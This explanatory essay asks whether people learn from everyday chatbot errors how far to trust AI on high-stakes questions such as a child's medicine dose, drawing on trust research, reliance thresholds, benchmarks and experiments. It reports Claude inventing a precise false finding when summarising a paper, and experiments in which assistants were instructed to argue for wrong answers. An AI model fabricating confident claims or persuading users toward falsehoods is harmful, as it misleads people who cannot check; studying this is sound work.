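# Do everyday AI errors teach people how far to trust AI when the stakes are high?

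## What does it mean to trust an AI the right amount?

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to settle trivia, plan trips and draft emails, and they see the chatbots make mistakes, many of them nearly harmless. They also ask chatbots questions where a mistake could do serious harm. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reported for Penn State University that users increasingly turn to chatbots on subjects from personal finance to health.

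Suppose a woman asks a chatbot who directed a film she has seen a dozen times, and it names the wrong person. She notices and corrects it. A few weeks later, her son has a fever in the middle of the night, and she asks the same chatbot how much of a medicine a child of his weight can take. The reply is as fluent as the one about the film. Has the earlier mistake taught her anything about what to do now?

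She may trust the chatbot too much and measure out the dose without checking the packet. Or she may have decided, after the film, that chatbots are useless, and so ignore a correct warning that the dose she had in mind is too high. The tone of the reply will not help her much in deciding whether to trust it. In the study McVerry describes, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that users trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when it gave them misinformation.

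### Trust and reliance

The terms for this problem come from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of that research, defines trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that a machine or a person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. In the woman's case, trust is how likely she thinks it is that the chatbot's answer is right, and reliance is giving her son the dose.

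Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but it isn't the only influence. Lee and See also name workload, self-confidence, shortage of time and the effort of using the machine. Someone who trusts a chatbot may check the medicine packet instead because it is closer to hand, while someone who doubts the chatbot may follow its advice at three in the morning because the pharmacy is shut.

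Some researchers don't distinguish trust from reliance. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, uses "trust in AI" to mean reliance under uncertainty, partly because experiments can observe what people do more easily than what they expect. The older distinction is still useful for asking what mistakes teach, because a mistake might lower the woman's opinion of the chatbot without changing what she does, and using one word for both would hide that.

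In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways that reliance fails, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

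Writers on AI now mostly use the terms overreliance and underreliance. A user overrelies when she accepts an output she should have rejected or checked, and underrelies when she rejects one she should have accepted. Both judgments depend on what she knew when she decided. A parent who gives a dose suggested by an AI without checking it has overrelied if nothing she knew justified skipping the check, even if the dose is correct. Irlenbusch notes that in experiments, use alone cannot show whether reliance was appropriate, because that depends on the evidence about how well the system performs.

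### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between how reliable a user thinks a system is and its actual reliability. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Trust is well calibrated along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent distrust, which leads to disuse. If a chatbot answers 90% of a certain kind of question correctly, a user who expects 90% is well calibrated, one who expects 99% overtrusts it, and one who expects 60% distrusts it.

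High trust is therefore not a fault in itself, and people with high trust may even be good at catching failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures in one condition, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people with high trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

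The usefulness of someone's trust also depends on its resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A user who trusts a system that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust varies across a system's functions and tasks, and over time. Lee and See call it functional when a person trusts one mode or sub-function more than another, and temporal when trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A user with high specificity might trust a chatbot to fix her spelling but not to add up her receipts, and might trust it less on recent news when it has no web access.

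Without specificity, trust can be well calibrated on average but wrong on every topic. For example, a chatbot might be right on 98% of film questions and 80% of dosage questions. A user who asks equal numbers of each and expects it to be right 89% of the time on both has the correct overall estimate. But she trusts the chatbot too little on films and too much on dosages, where misplaced trust could hurt somebody.

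### How sure is sure enough?

Even with perfect calibration, whether the woman should act also depends on the stakes. She has to weigh what she would lose by acting on a wrong answer against what she would gain by acting on a right one.

Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. Acting on a right answer gains her *G*, acting on a wrong one loses her *L*, and doing nothing leaves her where she was. If she acts, her expected result is

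*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Acting beats doing nothing when this is greater than zero, that is, when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*, and so

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

The right-hand side is the reliance threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which an answer is worth acting on without checking. It depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. When *L* equals *G*, the threshold is 50%. When the loss from a wrong answer is nineteen times the gain from a right one, it is 95%, and at ninety-nine times it is 99%. For a restaurant recommendation, where the loss from a bad meal might be a quarter of the gain from a good one, the threshold is 20%.

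The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but the woman can also read the packet. Suppose that this check always reveals whether the answer is right, and that its time and trouble amount to a loss of *C*. If she checks first, she still gains *G* when the answer is right and avoids losing *L* when it is wrong, so her expected result is *pG* − *C*. Skipping the check is better only when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *C*, or when *p* is above 1 − *C*/*L*. If *G* is 1, *L* is 19 and *C* is 0.1, the threshold for acting without checking rises from 95% to about 99.5%. An answer can therefore be reliable enough to act on when she has no way to check it, but not when she can read the packet.

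A high threshold also requires a much more precise estimate of the AI's accuracy. For someone settling a film argument, where the threshold is 50%, it makes no difference whether a chatbot is right 90% or 99% of the time. Where the threshold is 95%, only the chatbot that is right 99% of the time is accurate enough to rely on. Many people will learn little more from casual use than that the chatbot is "usually right", which is consistent with both figures.

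The threshold also makes behaviour harder to interpret. If the woman thinks the chatbot is right 90% of the time on every subject, she should still accept its word on films but check the dose of a child's medicine. An observer who saw her check the packet could not tell whether the film mistake had lowered her trust or whether she would have checked anyway. Evidence that people take more care when more is at stake does not, on its own, show that they learned from low-stakes AI errors.

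People also don't apply the threshold as precisely as the algebra does. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The experiments used questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. Participants with access to that advice almost never declined. They were correct about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. When accuracy was rewarded and errors were penalised, participants sought and followed the advice less and declined more often, but they still declined far less often than people without AI. Because the questions were selected this way, the results don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. They do suggest that raising the penalty for error moves behaviour in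 the right direction, but can leave people much less willing to decline than they would be without AI.

### Four steps from a cheap mistake to a costly decision

The AI's mistake about the film can help the woman make a better decision about the dose only if she notices the mistake, learns from it, sees that the lesson also applies to medicine, and acts on it when her son is ill.

Whether a reader notices an error depends on what she already knows. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper. Claude replied that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but it was a qualitative study of poetry workshops on environmental change and had not looked at memory. Illingworth had written the paper, and says this was the only reason the error came to light. The summary was well written, and the precise figure made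 it look checked. A reader who did not know the paper would have believed the false finding and, if anything, trusted the chatbot slightly more.

Once the woman has noticed the mistake, she has to revise her estimate of how reliable the chatbot is. She might not do so if she blames the way she phrased the question, treats the mistake as a fluke, or forgets it.

Whether the lesson carries over to the dose depends on what she thinks went wrong. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a machine's performance (what it has done so far) from trust based on its process (how it works), and note that people infer one from the other. If the woman concludes that the chatbot is bad at questions about film directors, she has learned about its performance on one kind of question, and she can't infer anything about medicine from that. But if she concludes that it can sound confident whether or not its facts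 are right, she has learned something about its process, which also applies to the dose.

Learning from low-stakes mistakes means letting experience with one task change trust in another. This is in tension with Lee and See's recommendation of high functional specificity, which keeps trust specific to each function. A user whose trust was perfectly specific would not let the film mistake change how far she trusts AI about medicine, unless she had some reason to think that the two tasks fail together. Generalizing from one task to another helps only where reliability on the first is a fair guide to reliability on the second, and AI can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks they find hard. Generalizing too far leads to underreliance, as when the woman ignores a sound warning about her son's medicine because of a mistake about a film.

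She still has to act on the lesson. When she decides, she has to remember that she now trusts the AI less, and see that she needs to be more certain about a dose than about a film credit. Tiredness, hurry and having no one else to ask can get in the way, much as time and effort do for Lee and See's machine operators.

An everyday error improves a high-stakes decision only if all four steps succeed. If, hypothetically, each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others, only about 24% of everyday errors would improve such a decision. So good evidence for one step, such as an experiment in which trust falls after a visible error, does little to show that all four succeed.

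### Two expectations

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, takes the hopeful view of everyday errors. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argues for releasing gradually more powerful systems on the way to AGI, by which it means AI that is generally smarter than humans. It calls this policy iterative deployment. OpenAI argues that a gradual transition gives people time to "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" and lets society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". It restated the case in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), arguing that introducing AI in small increments helps safety because people can adapt as they go.

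In this argument, the company does much of the learning. Fortune (2025) summarised iterative deployment as releasing systems, studying how users interact with them and refining safety measures on that evidence. That process could work well even if users never became better judges of a chatbot's answers. But in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best" and defended shipping imperfect products, in part because people also need time "to learn how to use the tool". None of these statements includes the claim that someone who catches a wrong film credit will then double-check a dose, but the idea that minor errors teach people how far to trust AI depends on that extra step.

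The opposite expectation is that people become complacent when a machine seldom fails, and pay less attention to it. Parasuraman and Riley list the reliability and consistency of automation among the things that affect how well people monitor it. OpenAI likewise warns, in the safety document attached to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), that hallucinations, meaning false or nonsensical output, can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users build up trust when a model gives them correct information on subjects they know something about. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal test of avoiding false claims about the world, an improvement that also leaves users with fewer mistakes to learn from.

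Both expectations assume that people learn from using AI, but they differ over which experiences people learn from. The woman can judge the chatbot's answers about films she loves, so she will catch its errors there, but she will also see it get one question after another right. If the errors affect her more, she may be cautious about the dosage question. If the right answers affect her more, she will get into the habit of accepting what the chatbot tells her and bring that habit to a subject where she cannot spot a mistake by herself.

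## What should an everyday error tell you about a high-stakes answer?

To judge whether people draw the right lesson from a wrong film credit, we need to know what the right lesson is. If the woman revised her estimates exactly as far as the evidence warrants, how much less would she trust the chatbot about her son's medicine?

The answer depends on how closely the chatbot's accuracy on everyday questions tracks its accuracy on high-stakes ones. She doesn't know exactly how good her chatbot is, so it could be any of a range of systems, some better and some worse. The correlation *r* measures how strongly doing better on everyday questions goes with doing better on high-stakes ones across those systems. Knowing one accuracy lets her work out the other if *r* is 1, but doesn't help her estimate it at all if *r* is 0.

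Let *E* and *H* be the accuracies she expects on everyday and high-stakes questions, and let *s*ₑ and *s*ₕ be the spread (the standard deviation) of the possibilities around each. If use shows that everyday accuracy is really *e*, the standard straight-line prediction for high-stakes accuracy is

*H* + *r* × (*s*ₕ / *s*ₑ) × (*e* − *E*).

Suppose she expected the chatbot to get 90% of everyday questions and 85% of high-stakes ones right, with the same spread around each estimate. If long use shows that its everyday accuracy is only 80%, she should lower her high-stakes estimate by *r* times the ten-point shortfall. If it does better on everyday questions than she expected, she should use the same formula to raise her high-stakes estimate.

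| Correlation *r* | High-stakes estimate if everyday accuracy proves to be 80% | High-stakes estimate if it proves to be 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 93% |

Every figure in the table is below 95%, the reliance threshold for a loss nineteen times the gain, so she should check the dose whatever *r* is. She should have been checking it even before the chatbot got a film wrong, because her estimate of 85% was already too low, and it stays at 85% if *r* is 0. Even a flawless everyday record would raise her estimate only to 95%, and only if *r* were 1.

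An everyday error should change what she does only if it moves her estimate across the threshold. If she had started with a high-stakes estimate of 97%, the same ten-point shortfall would take her below 95% for any *r* above 0.2. In an experiment, a participant whose trust in medical answers doesn't change after a trivia error may be reasoning well, if trivia and medical accuracy are unrelated, but may still be making a mistake by acting on an answer with an 85% chance of being right.

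A single mistake is also much weaker evidence than an established accuracy of 80%. Suppose she is as confident in her 90% estimate as if she had checked 20 answers and found 18 right. One more wrong answer makes it 18 out of 21, or about 86%. With *r* at 0.5 and equal spread, her high-stakes estimate falls by about two points, from 85% to 83%. If she were as confident as if she had checked 200 answers, the same mistake would lower her everyday estimate only from 90% to 89.6%.

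One more right answer would have raised her estimate from 18 out of 20 to 19 out of 21, a gain of about half a percentage point. The error moves her estimate about nine times as far because she expected nine right answers for every error. Reacting more strongly to an error than to a right answer is therefore a bias only when the reaction is out of proportion to how surprising the error was.

### How little a clean record proves

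What if she never sees a mistake? If the chatbot's true error rate is *x*, and the questions are independent, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *x*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *x*) ≈ −3. For small *x*, ln(1 − *x*) is close to −*x*, so

*x* ≈ 3/*n*.

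Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* checked answers with no error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*, because a higher true rate would produce an error-free record less than one time in twenty. She would need about 60 checked answers without an error to support a claim of 95% accuracy, about 300 for 99%, and about 3,000 for 99.9%. If one answer was wrong, she would need a little over 90 to support the 95% claim. Even ten answers without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as about 26%. That figure comes from the exact calculation, since the rule of three gives a slightly high bound when *n* is small.

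Only checked answers count towards *n*. If she has asked a thousand questions and verified thirty of the replies, *n* is 30 and the upper bound is 10%. She doesn't know how many of the other 970 were right. The thirty also don't represent the rest if she checked only answers on subjects she knew well.

The answers she checks must also be the right kind. Sixty correct film credits support a claim of 95% accuracy on film credits, but they bear on medicine only through *r*. For direct evidence about medicine, she would have to check medical answers. At one a week, she would need more than a year to check 60 and nearly 58 years to check 3,000, and her chatbot would go through many versions in that time.

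The rule uses only her own record, and she may have other reasons for confidence, such as published test results. Even so, someone who uses a chatbot casually can find out within a few weeks that it is wrong a quarter of the time, but can't tell whether it is right 99% or 99.9% of the time.

### Jaggedness

So far we have taken the woman's *r* as given. Its size depends on how AI ability is distributed over tasks. That ability is jagged, meaning that systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at some people find hard. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar.

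Gans, an economist, builds a mathematical model of this unevenness. In the model, all possible tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. Each task's correct answer is a number, and these numbers follow a random walk along the line. The answers to two tasks therefore tend to differ more the farther apart the tasks are.

The AI knows the right answer at scattered "knowledge points". For a task between two of them, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off the value. If the task lies at distance *a* from one knowledge point and *b* from the next, the expected squared error is

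*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The error is zero at a knowledge point and greatest halfway between two points, where it equals a quarter of the gap between them. A question close to something the AI knows will therefore get a good answer. The user, who sees only the answers, can't see when a slightly different question falls inside a wide gap and may get a bad one.

Gans illustrates the effect on users by comparing the task space to a river and the knowledge points to the pylons of a bridge. The bridge alternates between short spans of 2 metres and long ones of 8 metres, which sag more. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who considers anything over 6 metres unsafe would be right to stay off, even though the engineer's average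 is below that limit.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. In the full model, knowledge points fall at random with an average density of λ per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ, but a randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages 2/λ. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what you would calculate from the average gap.

The model represents stakes as a tolerance for error, *q*, which is small when mistakes are harmful or hard to check. Using the AI is worth 1 − (expected squared error)/*q*, and doing without it is worth 0. A user who can't see the gaps should therefore adopt the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). A user who can see them should use it on exactly the tasks where the expected squared error is below *q*. The second user always gains something from the AI, even when the first should avoid it altogether.

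In this model, the problem remains even in bigger and better-trained systems. Doubling the density of pylons shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Errors become smaller everywhere but stay just as uneven relative to the average.

That last result follows largely from the assumption that progress adds knowledge points at random. A company could instead add them in the widest gaps, which Gans calculates would benefit users most. The inspection paradox likewise depends on users' questions being spread evenly along the line. If everyday questions cluster where knowledge points are dense, as they might for popular films and famous cities, casual users will meet fewer errors than the model predicts. Their everyday experience would then be a worse guide to an unusual medical question, which could fall in a wide gap that everyday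 questions don't reach.

The model also suggests where *r* comes from. If the woman knew λ, she could infer from an error about a film that the film lies in a wide gap, but she would learn nothing about a medicine far along the line, because distant gaps are independent. She doesn't know λ, though, and a wrong answer makes it a little more likely that knowledge points are sparse everywhere, so it should slightly lower her estimate for medicine. The less she knows about the system's general quality, the more she can learn from an error in one place about all the others.

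Gans similarly models a user who starts with beliefs about which tasks resemble each other. After checking an answer, she revises the error she expects on any other task in proportion to the covariance she believes the two tasks have. If that covariance is zero, she revises nothing, which is the *r* = 0 row of the table. How much checking a film credit changes the error she expects on a dose therefore depends largely on whether she groups the two tasks together.

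There is a limit to how fast a user can learn where an AI is reliable, even if she deliberately tests it where she is least sure. After *t* checks, Gans's bound on her remaining uncertainty about the least-understood task is roughly proportional to γ/*t*. Here γ measures how complicated the pattern of reliable and unreliable tasks is, given her beliefs about which tasks are similar, and it grows with *t*. For a narrow routine, such as filling in the same form each week, γ grows slowly and she can learn the pattern quickly. When she asks open-ended questions about anything, γ can grow almost as fast as *t*, so each further check teaches her little about the overall pattern.

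### How closely do abilities go together?

Test results from late 2026 show both general quality and unevenness. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, compared leading systems on the nine tests in version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Six models came top of at least one test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on three, including a test of real-world coding. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on research-level physics and on scientific research tasks.

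Kimi K3.1 Pro had the most uneven results. It came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where AI agents do scientific work through the same kind of text-based interface, it scored 34%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A user who had seen it excel at the coding tasks would have had good reason to expect a higher score on the scientific ones.

Two models can also match on one ability and differ on another within the same exam. On HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but on the knowledge questions Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%.

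Across a wider range of models, however, those that do well on one test tend to do well on another. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on the coding test that it led and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model, scored 28% and 13% on the same two tests. The correlation therefore depends on which models the woman is considering. If her chatbot could be anything from a small, cheap model to one of the best, a silly mistake is evidence that it is one of the weak ones, and she should worry about its medical answers too. If she already knows that she is using a leading model, she learns less from the mistake, because leading models differ mostly in which tasks they do well.

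None of this evidence measures *r* for film credits and children's doses. The nine tests are all far harder than everyday questions, so they only compare one demanding task with another. The results make both extremes in the table look implausible, but most values between them remain possible. Still, because the best models perform unevenly, Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a model for the particular use, rather than by general performance, when knowledge matters.

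### When the right lesson is to trust AI more

A jagged system can fail at something easy and still succeed at something harder, although people tend to assume it can't. Medicine offers an example. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis.

*SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues) describes the test that Microsoft used. The system or doctor starts with a short summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests one at a time before giving a final answer. A "gatekeeper" program supplies results from the full case report and makes up realistic ones where the report has none. An automated judge then scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the true one, and 4 or 5 counts as correct.

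On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. The doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and web searches, according to Park (2026) in the South Korean outlet iNews24. On cases from American emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The comparison somewhat favors the AI. The doctors were generalists working alone, and Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, points out that specialists or teams usually take such difficult cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation also could not establish what happens to patients. MAI-DxO is a purpose-built system that orders its own tests, whereas a chatbot on a parent's phone has only the information the parent types. But Sizov reports that much of the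 improvement came from stronger underlying models, and the best results came from OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These results should raise the estimate of someone who had concluded from a few absurd mistakes that AI must be hopeless at medicine. They test medical ability directly, so they should count for much more than anything she could infer from films through *r*. But 83% is well short of a 95% threshold, so with that threshold she shouldn't act on a diagnosis unchecked, even if the source is better than a general physician on the same case.

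The chatbot may, however, be accurate enough for her to heed its warnings. Suppose it warns her that her planned dose is too high. Heeding a false warning means an unnecessary phone call to a pharmacist, while heeding a true one prevents a harm nineteen times as large. This reverses the earlier ratio of loss to gain, so the reliance threshold is now 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Every estimate in the table is above that threshold, including the lowest at 75%, so she should make the call. With the same level of trust in the chatbot, she should therefore take its warning seriously but not rely on it to choose a dose.

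Gans's model suggests how people could miss this kind of good news. A user who has decided that AI is unsafe for medicine stops asking it medical questions, so she gets no new evidence about how well it answers them. If a later version becomes much better at medicine, her experience with films and recipes won't reveal it. Gans shows that under these conditions, an improvement in tasks she has stopped trying makes no difference to her until she tries them again, unless she considers them similar to tasks she still tries.

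How much an error should lower her trust also depends on which model made it. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on a wide range of subjects and lets a model decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, out of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give very different rates for leading models.

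| Model | Hallucination rate | Month of report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November |

A model with a high rate can still answer many questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest rate in the table, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly. The rate affects how far a confident answer can be trusted. Gemini 4 Argon got about 48% of the questions right and about 2% wrong, and declined the rest, so when it did answer, it was right about 96% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5's overall score on the test, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it got roughly 65% right and 17% wrong. It answered more questions correctly than Argon, but when it gave an answer, it was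 right only about 79% of the time.

These hard questions test what a model can recall, so the percentages would be higher for popular films, and perhaps for a chatbot that searches the web. But an ideal reasoner would react differently to the same wrong film credit from the two models. The test results would lead her to roughly expect a confident wrong answer from Claude Opus 5.5, so it should hardly change her mind. The same answer from Argon would surprise her, so she should revise her estimate more.

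She would also have to notice when the model changes. Google's move from Argon to Carbon raised the share of right answers by ten percentage points and nearly tripled the hallucination rate. Someone who used OpenAI's top model through the autumn went from GPT-6 Astra, with a hallucination rate of 50%, to GPT-6.2 Astra, with a rate of 59%. By November, what she had learned about how often it guesses was out of date, and she would not have found that out by asking an occasional question about films.

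## Do people notice everyday errors in the first place?

A wrong film credit can lower the woman's trust in her chatbot only if she finds out it was wrong. Most people know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, about three-quarters said they check its output at least some of the time. But someone can know that AI makes mistakes and still not know which of its answers were wrong.

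If she treats every answer as right unless she catches an error, she will count the errors she misses as successes. Let *x* be the chatbot's error rate and *d* the share of its errors that she notices. The chatbot will then seem right 1 − *xd* of the time. If it gets 10% of answers wrong and she notices 30% of those errors, it will look 97% accurate. That is above the 95% reliance threshold, even though its true accuracy is only 90%.

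When a chatbot improves, its error rate can seem to fall more than it really does. Suppose an update halves the error rate from 20% to 10%, but the remaining errors are subtler, so a user notices one in ten of them instead of half. She used to notice an error in one of every ten answers, and now she notices one in every hundred, a 90% drop.

### Which errors people catch

People tend to miss well-written errors. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) became worse at recognizing chatbots' errors as the answers grew more plausible and fluent. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, gives examples of both obvious and subtle errors. In a question about owning dogs or cats, the AI brought in birds and fishes, which any student would notice. But in eight cases its explanation confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an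 order (small, medium, large), with variables whose categories have none. A student who needed the explanation would be unlikely to notice that mistake.

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) likewise concludes that flawed reasoning goes unnoticed because detecting it takes expertise. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One looked for a "weird way to say it", which fails when a wrong answer is smoothly phrased. People who think they can usually tell also cannot count the errors they missed.

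Some users recognize that they may miss errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of chatbots. Among the 187 who used them, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One unsure respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Of those who had noticed hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by their poor content, so they might well have missed a polished falsehood.

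Of the participants, 38% said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Yet some of those who said they always verify also admitted relying on AI summaries without checking them. It may not have occurred to them that a summary could be false. Checking a summary also means reading the original, which takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

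About half of the participants said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. Those figures partly reflect the survey, which showed people a labelled example of a hallucination. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, lost trust on seeing the example and wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Months of use had apparently not taught this person that ChatGPT could make such errors. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the participants came through a university, LinkedIn and email, and described their own habits.

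### Learning with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much people learn when nobody tells them which answers were wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say whether a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth the same size would be smoother. Intuition was a poor guide to the answers, and people in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing at random.

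Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes per question, and answered again. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. On the fifth, the assistant always opposed the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often it changed participants' minds.

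In Experiment 1, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of students, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. In Experiment 2, 128 students followed the same procedure but never learned the correct answers. The assistant's record made no difference, and the rates were 90%, 88% and 89%, respectively.

Those rates are high partly because the students felt unsure about the fifth question. Experiment 3, with 420 students, was a harder test of the assistant's influence because the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly chose who received feedback, and left out the mixed assistant. The table shows the share of students who gave up their correct answer after a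 conversation.

| | Assistant right on the first four questions | Assistant wrong on the first four questions |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so people didn't necessarily prefer the assistant that was always wrong. But without feedback, its four wrong answers in a row had no detectable effect on its influence. The pattern was similar among students who saw only a one-line hint, with no conversation or argument. With feedback, hints swayed 25% when the source had a good record and 6% when it had a bad one. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

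Feedback could also make students too trusting. Of those who had seen the assistant proved right four times, two-thirds then let it talk them out of a correct answer. OpenAI saw the same danger in more truthful models.

Feedback on errors also reduced reliance less than it might have. The students in Experiment 1 who had seen the assistant fail four times out of four rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% still adopted its answer on the last question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure to begin with. On a two-option question, a source that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, since you can pick the other answer, but only 39% of these students ended up with that answer.

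### When the user and the chatbot disagree

The students without feedback resisted many of the false claims. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them in conversation, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet they later trusted an assistant that had been wrong as readily as one that had been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

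That may have been reasonable. For each student, the researchers had chosen two questions the student had got right and two the student had got wrong, so a helpful assistant and an unhelpful one would each agree with the student twice and disagree twice. Students could identify the unhelpful one only by the quality of its arguments. Their confidence in their own answers was not much help either, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

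How much a disagreement reveals depends on how well the user knows the subject. Suppose the woman's chatbot is right 90% of the time, and she is right about her favorite films 95% of the time. If they disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is wrong. Assuming their errors are independent, the chance that she is right and the chatbot is wrong is 0.95 × 0.10, or 9.5%. The chance of the reverse is 0.05 × 0.90, or 4.5%. So when they disagree, the chatbot is wrong about 68% of the time.

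On a physics puzzle where she is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives 5.5% and 40.5%, so the chatbot is wrong in only about 12% of their disagreements and she should mainly doubt herself. People can therefore learn from AI errors without outside feedback, but only on subjects they know well. The experiments used puzzles that fooled many people, so they probably understate how much someone learns from a chatbot's mistakes about her own job or her favorite films. Questions about an unfamiliar medicine are more like the puzzles.

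### Do people treat human advisors the same way?

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues had 263 adults take advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. Both kinds of advisor had the same instructions to argue for a given answer. Everyone received feedback, and each advisor was either helpful or mixed. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time.

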